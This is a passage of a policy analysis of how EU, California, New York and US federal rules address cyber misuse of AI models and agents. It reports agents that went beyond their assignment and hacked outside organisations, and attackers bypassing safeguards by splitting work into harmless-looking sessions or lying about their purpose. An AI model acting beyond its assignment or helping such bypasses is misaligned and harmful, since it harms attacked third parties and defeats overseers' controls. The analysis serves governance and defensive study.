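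The document also defines a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. For misuse, an equivalent would be an attack that a safeguard blocked. Vendors that recorded these blocked attacks could show the records to auditors even if they had no incidents to report, and the records might reveal that one customer had tried the same attack from several accounts.

Other practices depend on an honest operator. Practice 1.3 is to give agents clear instructions about a task's scope and limits. This could have helped at OpenAI, where the models went far beyond their assignment, but in a case of misuse the attacker writes the instructions. Practice 3, monitoring for unexpected activity, has a similar weakness. A monitor that compares an agent's actions with its instructions can detect an uninstructed attack, which has little to do with the task, but may miss an attack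 the user requested. It would need to compare the actions with something the user does not control, such as proof that the network's owner agreed to them.

The response also has to depend on whether a customer directed the attack. After an uninstructed attack, the operator can shut down the agents, repair the sandbox and check that it works before restarting them, as practice 7 recommends. After an attack by a customer, the vendor's sandbox may need no repair, and the customer can return under another name or switch to another company's agent. The vendor therefore has to stop the agent to protect the current victim, and also find the customer's other accounts and warn other companies to protect future victims.

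In December 2026, CISA issued advice for government agencies and critical infrastructure operators facing AI-driven attacks (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*). Faster containment by the victim is the only safeguard discussed here that does not depend on who supplied the agent, so it can also work against an attacker running an open-weight model at home.

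## What EU, California and New York law requires of model developers

The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law requiring developers of the most capable AI models to manage the risk of severe harm. These laws are mandatory, whereas developers need to follow AIUC-1 or ISO 42001 only if their customers insist on it. The EU's rules go furthest on cyber misuse because they cover attacks that people plan and direct. The two state laws count a cyberattack as catastrophic only if the model carries it out without meaningful human involvement.

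### Which developers the EU rules cover

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models, on which companies build agents. The strictest model rules apply to models with "systemic risk", whose abilities could cause serious harm on a large scale. A model falls into this group if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ computing operations or if the European Commission designates it (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, *AI Agents Under EU Law*, 2026).

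Article 55 of the Act requires developers of these models to test them (including by attacking them), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The article does not mention customers who use a model to break into computers. That detail is in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose Safety and Security chapter sets out ten commitments. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the final text of July 2025.

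By August 2025 the signatories of the voluntary Code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission by other means that it does. The Commission has suggested that such developers compare their measures with the Code and explain the gaps, and has warned that they may receive more requests for information.

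Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the Code creates a presumption of conformity with the Act, but the Code's objectives include a statement that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Under Article 55, developers gain the formal presumption by following a harmonised European standard, and they may rely on the Code until one exists. A signatory therefore has a recognised way to argue that it complies, but the Commission can still disagree.

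Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers replace their best models every few months, so this later deadline applies to few of the models an attacker would choose today.

### From identifying the risk to deciding on release

Developers must first identify systemic risks of any kind, including four that the Code requires every signatory to assess, however unlikely the developer thinks they are: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The Code's description of cyber offence covers large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure. It includes models that make such attacks much easier for unskilled people, and models that automate finding weaknesses, writing exploits or carrying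 out the attack. It covers both autonomous attacks and those directed by a person.

The developer then writes scenarios describing how the harm could happen. For cyber offence, one scenario might be based on the 2025 espionage campaign, in which attackers divided the work among many sessions and accounts. In another, a user with no security training might ask an agent to extort a hospital.

The developer must then test the model in ways that bring out its full abilities, including with the tools and software that would turn it into an agent. A quiz about network security would not be enough for a model that customers will connect to a terminal. The Code also calls for open-ended tests that might reveal unexpected abilities, and for information from outside the laboratory, such as past incidents. The developer uses all this to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.

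To judge that estimate, the developer needs risk tiers that it has defined in advance. They must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier that no model of the developer's has reached yet. Suppose a developer sets three cyber tiers:

1. The model helps a skilled attacker work faster.
2. The model breaks into a small, weakly defended network by itself.
3. The model breaks into a well-defended network while a security team is watching.

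Claude Mythos Preview would be in the second tier. GPT-6.2 Astra got into the much harder Zero Energy network, but no security team was watching, so strictly speaking it has not reached the third tier. The Code's safety margin has to allow for abilities that appear after testing, tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, and users who get around the safeguards, so a cautious developer would treat Astra as a third-tier model.

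Finally, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable with its safeguards in place. If it is not, the developer must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market, and then repeat the assessment. Before release, the developer must also send a report on the model to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.

The Code's weak point is that developers both define the tiers and decide what is acceptable, so two companies could put the same model in different tiers and both comply. Signatories must send the AI Office their full, unredacted risk framework within five business days of confirming it. This lets the Office see how they reached their decisions, but the public may see only a summary.

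### The mitigations that the Code lists

The Code requires safeguards that are appropriate to the risk and withstand attacks, such as attempts to bypass them. It gives eight examples and leaves the choice to the developer. Most can apply to agents, but they differ a lot in how much they would hinder an attacker.

| Mitigation | Use against cyber misuse of an agent |
|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Limited, because repairing software requires much of the same knowledge as attacking it |
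| Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs | Good if the monitor scores whole sessions and compares accounts; poor if it reads one message at a time |
| Training the model to refuse or give unhelpful answers | Stops plain requests; weak against work split into harmless-looking parts |
| Staged access, such as releasing first to vetted users | Keeps out attackers who fail vetting; does little once someone has access |
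| Tools that other companies can use to reduce the risk | Could give an agent vendor a session classifier it could not build itself |
| Techniques that give quantitative guarantees about behaviour | Not yet practical for a general-purpose agent |
| Techniques for safe ecosystems of agents, such as agent identifiers and incident monitoring | Written for agents; helps investigators trace an attack |
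| Emerging measures, such as making the model's reasoning readable | Could reveal a plan that no single command shows |

Gardhouse and colleagues think the Code's approach to mitigation is generally appropriate, but they expect filters and refusals to work less well when an agent does harm through a long series of actions. They are more hopeful about restricted access and staged release, although these measures give the developer no control over what customers later build with the model.

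Their criticism applies fairly to the filters most companies had when the Code appeared. But the Code does not limit monitoring to single messages, and a developer that did not monitor whole sessions after the 2025 campaign would struggle to call its safeguards appropriate. The Code's vagueness leaves room for better methods, but it also means regulators have no clear rule to cite when a developer does the minimum.

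Open-weight models are harder to fit into this scheme. Of the eight mitigations, only data filtering, refusal training and perhaps the last few stay with a model after people download it, and users can often remove the refusals with some further training. The Code does not prohibit open release, but a developer would have to show that the risk of releasing the model's parameters was acceptable. It mentions withholding the parameters at first as one form of staged access.

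### Outside evaluation and incident reports

Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators before release. A developer can skip this step if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early and found no suitable evaluator. The second exception matters in practice for cyber offence, because few organisations can build a realistic network and judge an attack on it. The Commission plans to increase their number. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen announced a call to expand the EU's own capacity for testing models, especially in cybersecurity, with the aim of having it ready by 2027.

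After release, the developer must give enough independent evaluators free access to its most advanced model versions, including versions with minimal safeguards, unless an equally safe model is already available to them. It may not retaliate against evaluators who test and publish in good faith. Testing a version with minimal safeguards shows what an attacker could gain by bypassing the safeguards. Evaluators also need the version customers use to find out how hard those safeguards are to bypass.

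Gardhouse and colleagues point out that outside evaluations happen only at set intervals, while misuse is deliberate and the people behind it try to hide it. An evaluation in March can't detect misuse that begins in May. The Code therefore relies on developers to monitor their own models after release, including by tracking violations of their usage rules.

Reporting deadlines depend on the harm. The developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and fifteen days to report serious harm to property. The breach category expressly includes cyberattacks, so it appears to cover a customer's attack on a third party, which AIUC-1's incident plans do not clearly cover.

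These deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a reporting deadline would not have helped Anthropic detect the 2025 campaign sooner. If the breaches counted as serious, the Code might have required an initial report to the AI Office about halfway through the ten days after detection, which Anthropic spent closing accounts and notifying victims.

### Enforcement since August 2026

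The Commission gained its enforcement powers over model developers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, require safeguards, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The Commission can fine a developer just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

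In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission describes technical discussions with developers as the "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where these are not enough.

Those powers are unusually intrusive on paper. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for every level of access that a developer's own employees have, including access to the model's weights and the systems that host the model. The developer may not impose limits that would seriously hamper the evaluation. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs of the evaluators' activity. This is a sensible precaution, because a developer that could watch a test for cyber misuse might fix only the bypasses it saw.

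Outside experts can run these tests for the Commission. It has to consider any contracts they had with the developer in at least the previous twelve months when judging their independence. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the law. A developer facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

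The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) adds that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

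In October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered subjects including security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". Monitoring is the most relevant to cyber misuse, because a developer that doesn't monitor use is unlikely to find an attacker who gets past the model's refusals.

The best-known inquiry concerns agents that acted without being told to. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. The cases are the Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's test incidents. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. On 24 November, Uuk's *The EU AI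 Act Newsletter #115* (2026) still described the Commission as questioning the two companies. None of this coverage mentions formal proceedings towards a fine.

Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The Commission could reasonably reply that Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that "may stem from the development" of a model, which would be an odd phrase if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this exclusion was probably meant for planned trials, and OpenAI never intended to test its models on Hugging Face.

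The outcome will matter less for misuse. Customers attack people with models that are already on the market, where the exemption does not apply.

Staffing may limit the Commission more than the law does. Before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

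### What the Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the European Parliament and the Council adopted in June 2026, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems but did not change the dates for model developers' duties. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

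Companies that train models currently have enforceable duties concerning cyber misuse. Companies that build agents on those models mostly do not, and many will have few such duties even after 2027.

### What falls on agent vendors and deployers

The AI Act has no legal category for "AI agents". Nannini and colleagues explain that an agent counts as an AI system, so when a vendor builds an agent on another company's model, the Act regulates both the model and the agent. The model developer is responsible for the model, and the vendor is responsible for the agent. They also found that, as of early 2026, the AI Office had published no specific guidance on agents.

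Under the EU AI Act, a vendor's duties depend mainly on whether its agent is high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, education and credit decisions, but not software development. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a typical coding agent falls under the transparency rules in Article 50, which require a system to tell people they are dealing with AI. This does not stop attackers, who already know they are using AI. The Cyber Resilience Act may apply when the agent's code goes into products, but it protects those products from attack and does not restrict attacks made with the agent.

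Millrace, the invented coding-agent vendor from the AIUC-1 example, would probably have no duty under the AI Act to look for customers who attack other people's networks. That could change if it sold the agent as suitable for any task. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 under which a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless the vendor clearly excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. Millrace could avoid this category by excluding recruitment and the other high-risk uses, but its agent would be just as useful to an attacker.

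Article 15 will require high-risk agents to be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit weaknesses to change how the system behaves. It lists attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this list fits agents poorly because each item is tampering at a single point, whereas someone can misuse an agent by having it carry out a malicious plan over time or combine actions that are harmless on their own. In the 2025 campaign, the scan, the password test and the database query could all have passed a check for manipulated inputs.

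The mismatch may go deeper than their argument suggests. Read literally, Article 15 covers hijacking by unauthorised third parties. A paying customer who asks a coding agent to scan a network is hardly an unauthorised third party, and the agent is working as designed. Article 15 could also be read to cover customers who bypass the agent's safeguards, since they exploit a weakness, but the 2025 attackers relied heavily on lying about their purpose.

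Article 9 is more promising because it requires vendors of high-risk systems to assess "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and it would be hard to call cyberattacks unforeseeable after so many public cases. But the article covers only risks that the vendor can reasonably reduce through design or by providing technical information. Restricting a hosted agent's network access would count as a design measure, but investigating a suspicious customer probably would not.

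The law requires even less of deployers to prevent misuse. Those using high-risk systems must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system and keep logs. A company that gives an agent to its staff might catch a dishonest employee this way. But an attacker who sets up an agent is also its deployer, and these duties won't deter them.

Under the Code, vendors can ask the model developer for the information they need to understand a model's abilities and limits, and should normally get an answer within 14 days. Millrace could use the reply for its F001 file. If the developer refuses, Millrace could report the refusal through a dedicated channel described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

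### What California's SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

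A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must cover thresholds for dangerous abilities, safeguards, use of outside assessors, protection of model weights and incident response. With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

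SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the law. Developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards, and they do not have to hire an outside assessor.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cyber ability. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them in this case. The two sides disagreed about how to read OpenAI's own wording, and this early dispute may have led other developers to promise less.

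### The cyberattack clause and what it leaves out

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evades the control of its developer or user; or, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", carries out a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed it.

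SB 53's condition about human oversight applies to cyberattacks as well as to the listed crimes. So a model that gives a person expert help with a cyberattack falls outside the definition if the person stays in charge, even if the attack shuts down every hospital in a city. Expert help with a biological weapon can fall within the definition even when a person is in charge.

This definition leaves out much of the misuse that has happened. In the 2025 espionage campaign, people made few decisions, but those were the important ones, so it would be hard to argue that there was no meaningful human intervention. The known damage was also far below the threshold. The law's incident reporting requirements depend largely on the same definition, so a developer that discovered a similar campaign today would probably not have to report it to California.

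SB 53 also does not define "meaningful". An operator who gives one instruction and leaves the agent unattended probably provides no meaningful oversight of the attack that follows, while one who approves every stage clearly does. A court might have to decide cases in between, such as an operator who repeatedly clicks "approve" without reading. A developer's lawyers would have an incentive to argue, whenever they could, that a human provided oversight.

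The clause may cover more attacks as agents become more independent. Google's Threat Intelligence Group described the exploit_agent attacks of November 2026 as fully automated, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed no human help in Zero Energy. Similar attacks could meet the oversight condition if they did enough damage. The clause covers what a model might foreseeably do, so a developer whose model can already attack alone should assess that risk before an attack happens.

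The EU's Code handles this better because it covers models that make sophisticated attacks much easier for unskilled people, so a developer has to consider people directing an agent as well as the agent acting alone. A large developer that sells in both the EU and California will probably write one set of policies to satisfy the EU's broader rule. Californians may then benefit from EU law, though their Attorney General could not necessarily enforce the parts that go beyond California law.

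### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it to bring it closer to California's SB 53. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses SB 53's thresholds for computing power and revenue and largely adopts its definition of catastrophic risk, including the rule that a cyberattack counts only if it happens without meaningful human oversight.

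The bill the legislature first passed in June 2025 had a similar gap. Its definition of critical harm required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and covered crimes by a model only if it acted with no meaningful human intervention. But it defined reportable incidents more widely. They could include unauthorised use of a model, or a critical failure of its controls, if this gave clear evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. A customer's use of a new way to bypass safeguards might have qualified even if it caused no harm. The amended law follows California's narrower approach.

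New York kept a shorter deadline than California, so developers will have 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a critical safety incident after determining that one has occurred. Cyberattacks are unlikely to trigger either deadline often, because few will meet the definition of a critical safety incident. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

| | EU AI Act and Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
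|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Same as SB 53 |
| Cyber harm covered | Large, sophisticated attacks, with or without a person in charge | Attacks without meaningful human oversight that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost over $1 billion | Largely the same as SB 53 |
| Published documents | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary | Framework and a report for each new model | Much the same as SB 53 |
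| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days; 5 for serious cyber breaches | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Enforceable from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The penalties in the state laws are small relative to the revenue of the companies they cover. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in enough to cover a $1 million penalty in about 26 minutes, while the EU could fine it up to $600 million. The state laws influence developers mainly through their publication requirements, which let journalists, customers and groups like the Midas Project compare a developer's conduct with its promises.

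Neither state law covers a vendor like Millrace, which has never trained a frontier model. Both laws cover developers of open-weight models if they cross the thresholds, but publishing a framework doesn't enable these developers to monitor people who run the model on their own computers.

### Federal attempts to override state law

The Trump administration wants a single national policy on AI in place of state laws. Congress rejected one attempt in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order he told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. In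 March 2026 the White House recommended a federal law that would override many state rules.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a successful court challenge, so a developer that stopped complying with SB 53 because of the order would be taking a legal risk. However, California's Office of Emergency Services can let developers meet SB 53's incident-reporting duty by complying with a federal rule that is at least as strict.

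## United States federal action: misuse guidance, a withdrawal order and an accord

Congress has not passed a counterpart to SB 53. The executive branch has drafted guidance on misuse, used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and signed an accord with six companies. The guidance describes safeguards in detail, but following it is voluntary. The export order took effect immediately, but there was no published standard that a developer could have met in advance.

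### NIST AI 800-1

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also called NIST AI 800-1, is a set of voluntary guidelines for companies that train large general-purpose models. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, released this second draft for public comment in January 2025. The guidelines cover only deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, not accidents. They count only the risk that a model adds to what attackers can already do, so a model that finds only the flaws a free scanner would find adds very little risk.

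The draft has seven objectives and 20 practices. For each practice, it lists documents that could show whether a company followed it.

| Objective | Practices | Example of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify misuse risk | Forecast the model's abilities from similar released models; describe who might misuse it and how; estimate likelihood and impact | A risk assessment for each type of attacker and attack |
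| 2. Plan to manage it | Match safeguards to expected abilities; plan the time and resources needed | Steps to take if tests show that the safeguards are too weak |
| 3. Protect the model from unauthorised access | Assess the risk of theft; keep security in proportion to it | Results of penetration tests |
| 4. Measure the risk | Test the model's abilities; have a red team try to get past the safeguards | The red team's goal, expertise, time and results |
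| 5. Mitigate before release | Add safeguards; assess the remaining risk; limit or delay the release if it is too high | The reasons for the release decision |
| 6. Monitor and respond | Look for misuse; respond to incidents; set up reporting channels; protect outside researchers; pay for reports of flaws | A description of the monitoring for each way of distributing the model |
| 7. Disclose | Publish transparency reports; share risk practices; report misuse | The public report |

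A red team is a group that attacks a system in order to find its weaknesses.

The lists of evidence make the draft easier to audit than most of the government guidance on agents. Its weak point is that the company decides on release by judging whether the remaining risk fits its own "risk tolerances", so two companies with the same test results could reach opposite decisions and both follow the guidelines. The EU's Code of Practice has the same problem, although a regulator can disagree with the company's judgment.

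The institute also advises companies that build products on someone else's model to pay particular attention to Objectives 5 and 6, which cover safeguards, monitoring and response. To follow this advice, Millrace, the invented coding-agent vendor, would need to watch for misuse by its own customers. It apparently needs only the model developer's test results to meet AIUC-1's requirement on cyber misuse.

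It is unclear whether NIST finalised the document. The draft was based partly on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on his first day in office, according to *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The practices are still useful to a developer or an auditor, but a company that claims to follow NIST AI 800-1 should specify which version.

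### What the draft recommends on cyber misuse

An appendix applies the objectives to cyberattacks. Because a developer cannot predict what every attacker will do, the institute suggests grouping attackers by motive and skill, then asking how the model would help each group. A model might let attackers carry out more attacks with the same resources (automation), succeed more often (attainment), or launch attacks when they previously lacked the skill to do so (accessibility).

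The institute gives a calculation for automation. Suppose a model fully automates a task that takes up 20 percent of the time an attack requires. Each attack then takes 80 percent as long, so an attacker can carry out 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If such attacks now cause $1 billion of damage a year, the model adds a risk of about $250 million a year.

The institute warns that the real relationship is unlikely to be this simple. Attackers may already have chosen the easiest targets, so extra attacks could succeed less often. Cheaper attacks could also attract more attackers, which would raise the estimate.

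The number of attacks grows quickly as the share of time saved rises. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the agent did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. If the operators saved that share of their time, the formula gives five to ten times as many attacks. That is roughly consistent with Jacob Klein's estimate of a ten-person team, although the formula ignores the time people spent building the attack software.

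For rare but very costly attacks, the institute suggests instead multiplying the damage by how much the model increases the likelihood of an attack. It gives the example of worms, programs that spread by themselves between computers, which have been among the most expensive attacks.

The draft anticipated quite well the methods used in the 2025 campaign, which Anthropic detected about eight months later. The institute warned that someone could ask for help finding weaknesses in code while posing as a developer who wanted to repair them, or request separate commands that are "malicious only when combined". It conceded that developers may be unable to block all such requests without blocking some legitimate work, and recommended combining refusals and filters with user accounts and monitoring of longer patterns of use.

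It also suggested releasing a highly capable model first to verified defenders, so they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get access. But companies are often slow to install security updates, and many old systems can no longer receive them, so a head start of a few weeks mainly helps organisations that already keep their software up to date.

The appendix includes the risk that people who want a model for hacking may be able to steal it by hacking the company that holds it. Account checks and monitoring no longer matter once the model is stolen, so the institute treats the developer's own security as part of preventing misuse.

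### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, attributes the order to Anthropic's April announcement that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities.

Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order instructs national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. They must then design a framework through which developers may voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for review. The government can get access to such a model up to 30 days before release. An earlier version allowed 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*.

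According to the legal publication Just Security, the order also creates a clearinghouse where AI companies and critical infrastructure operators can work together on software weaknesses. This could reduce the damage from misuse even when a developer's safeguards fail, because an attacker with a very capable model still needs a weakness to exploit.

Section 3 states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights thinks the benchmark still provides the foundation a mandatory system would need, because the government could use it to measure when a model has become dangerous.

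A benchmark of abilities can show that a model is able to break into a network, but not whether a customer could get the released product to do so with its classifiers running and its accounts monitored. The government's first major intervention after the order concerned this second question.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute. The order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's employees, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

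Anthropic indicated that the government was worried about a possible way to bypass the safeguards limiting Fable 5's use for certain cyber tasks, such as finding software weaknesses. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, adds that the company called the issue narrow and had received no detailed written support for the government's position. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a report from Amazon apparently prompted the order, which had no formal tests or agreed thresholds to support it.

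Nationality is a poor way to separate attackers from other users. A ban on foreign users makes some sense if the fear is that a foreign intelligence service will use the model. But if the problem is a way to bypass the model's safeguards, American criminals can still use it, and a hospital's security team in Canada loses a tool for finding its own weaknesses.

The order also left Anthropic's less powerful models available, including Claude Opus 4.8. All the cyber misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report involved these models, which had weaker safeguards than the withdrawn ones. The withdrawal could still prevent harm, because attackers could do far more damage with a more capable model.

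A developer following the draft of NIST AI 800-1 might have assessed the same bypass by asking how much it helped an attacker compared with other available tools, whether the method was likely to become public, and how quickly the developer could fix the flaw. The draft describes safeguards as often brittle, so finding a bypass is not surprising in itself. It lists discontinuing a model as a possible response, but for a model that displays "sufficiently extreme misuse risk" after release.

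Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July through its own platforms, including Claude Code, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. The 19-day withdrawal suggested to other developers that they could lose a product over a single bypass of its cyber safeguards, even one they considered minor. No developer could meet a standard that tolerated no bypasses, because none can guarantee that nobody will ever find one. A workable standard would have to state how much harmful help a bypass may give, how easy it may be to repeat, and how long the developer has to close it.

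### Whether using a model is an export

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, explains why the legal basis for the order is doubtful. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it confidentially tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but the letter itself applied to all foreign nationals. It did not explain which military-intelligence uses the two models made possible.

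The main difficulty is the word "export". Under US rules, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, but only if the company "releases" it. People who use Fable send questions over the internet and get answers, but they never receive the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. In 2016 the department explained that potential access to technology alone is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

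The department's best reply is probably that a user could extract some of the technology without seeing the weights, through distillation, which means asking a model an enormous number of questions and using the answers to train another model. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the rules on releases to foreigners exclude object code, the version of a program that computers run, even though a skilled person can, with much effort, reconstruct the source code from it.

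Before the withdrawal, Just Security had argued that the administration could not create a permit system without an existing statute or a new one, and that the courts would immediately block any attempt. The Commerce Department cited an existing statute, but the courts had little time to consider whether it applied, because the models were available again eight days after the company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. An order can therefore affect how the whole industry releases its models even if it ends before a judge rules on whether it was lawful.

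### GPT-5.6 and the argument about licensing

On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still unavailable, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The company wrote that it had planned a wider launch and was limiting the release at the government's request.

Accounts differ on who chose the partners. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by a risk intelligence firm, describes them as "vetted by the federal government", which would mean that federal officials controlled who could use a commercial product. OpenAI said only that it had told the government about their participation, and added that it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July, according to an Axios report cited by the Center for American Progress.

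A limited first release is close to what NIST AI 800-1 recommends for models with strong cyber abilities. However, the preview lasted about twelve days, which gave defenders very little time to find weaknesses, write fixes and get other organisations to install them.

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argues that the government has created a licensing system in practice. He makes this argument in an article for the think tank and in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), published by the legal publication Lawfare, where he also lists what the public still does not know. He says the government now influences the standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it, which are the main things a licensing authority decides. He thinks the order against Anthropic worked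 as a threat to every other developer, so OpenAI's agreement two weeks later was voluntary only in name.

People with quite different politics agree with him. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also described the order as creating an involuntary system of approval before release. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter called the government's case-by-case interventions a "shadow AI policy".

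The administration treats companies' cooperation as voluntary. The executive order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, and *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), a fact sheet on the order, lists removing "onerous regulations" among the aims of the president's AI policy. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in September the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

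Conner has the better argument about what happened in June and July, because a company that has just seen its main competitor lose two products is not entirely free to refuse a request. It is harder to judge whether this amounts to a licensing system, which would normally have public criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal. Transformer makes a similar point, calling the arrangement the worst version of licensing, "arbitrary" and imposed after the fact.

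Conner accepts that the executive branch may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to define that power and limit it through mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. Without such limits, he warns, an administration could delay one company's model and approve a rival's for political or financial reasons.

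The government reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner's open questions include which models it covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction could affect bodies like the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests American models for hacking abilities.

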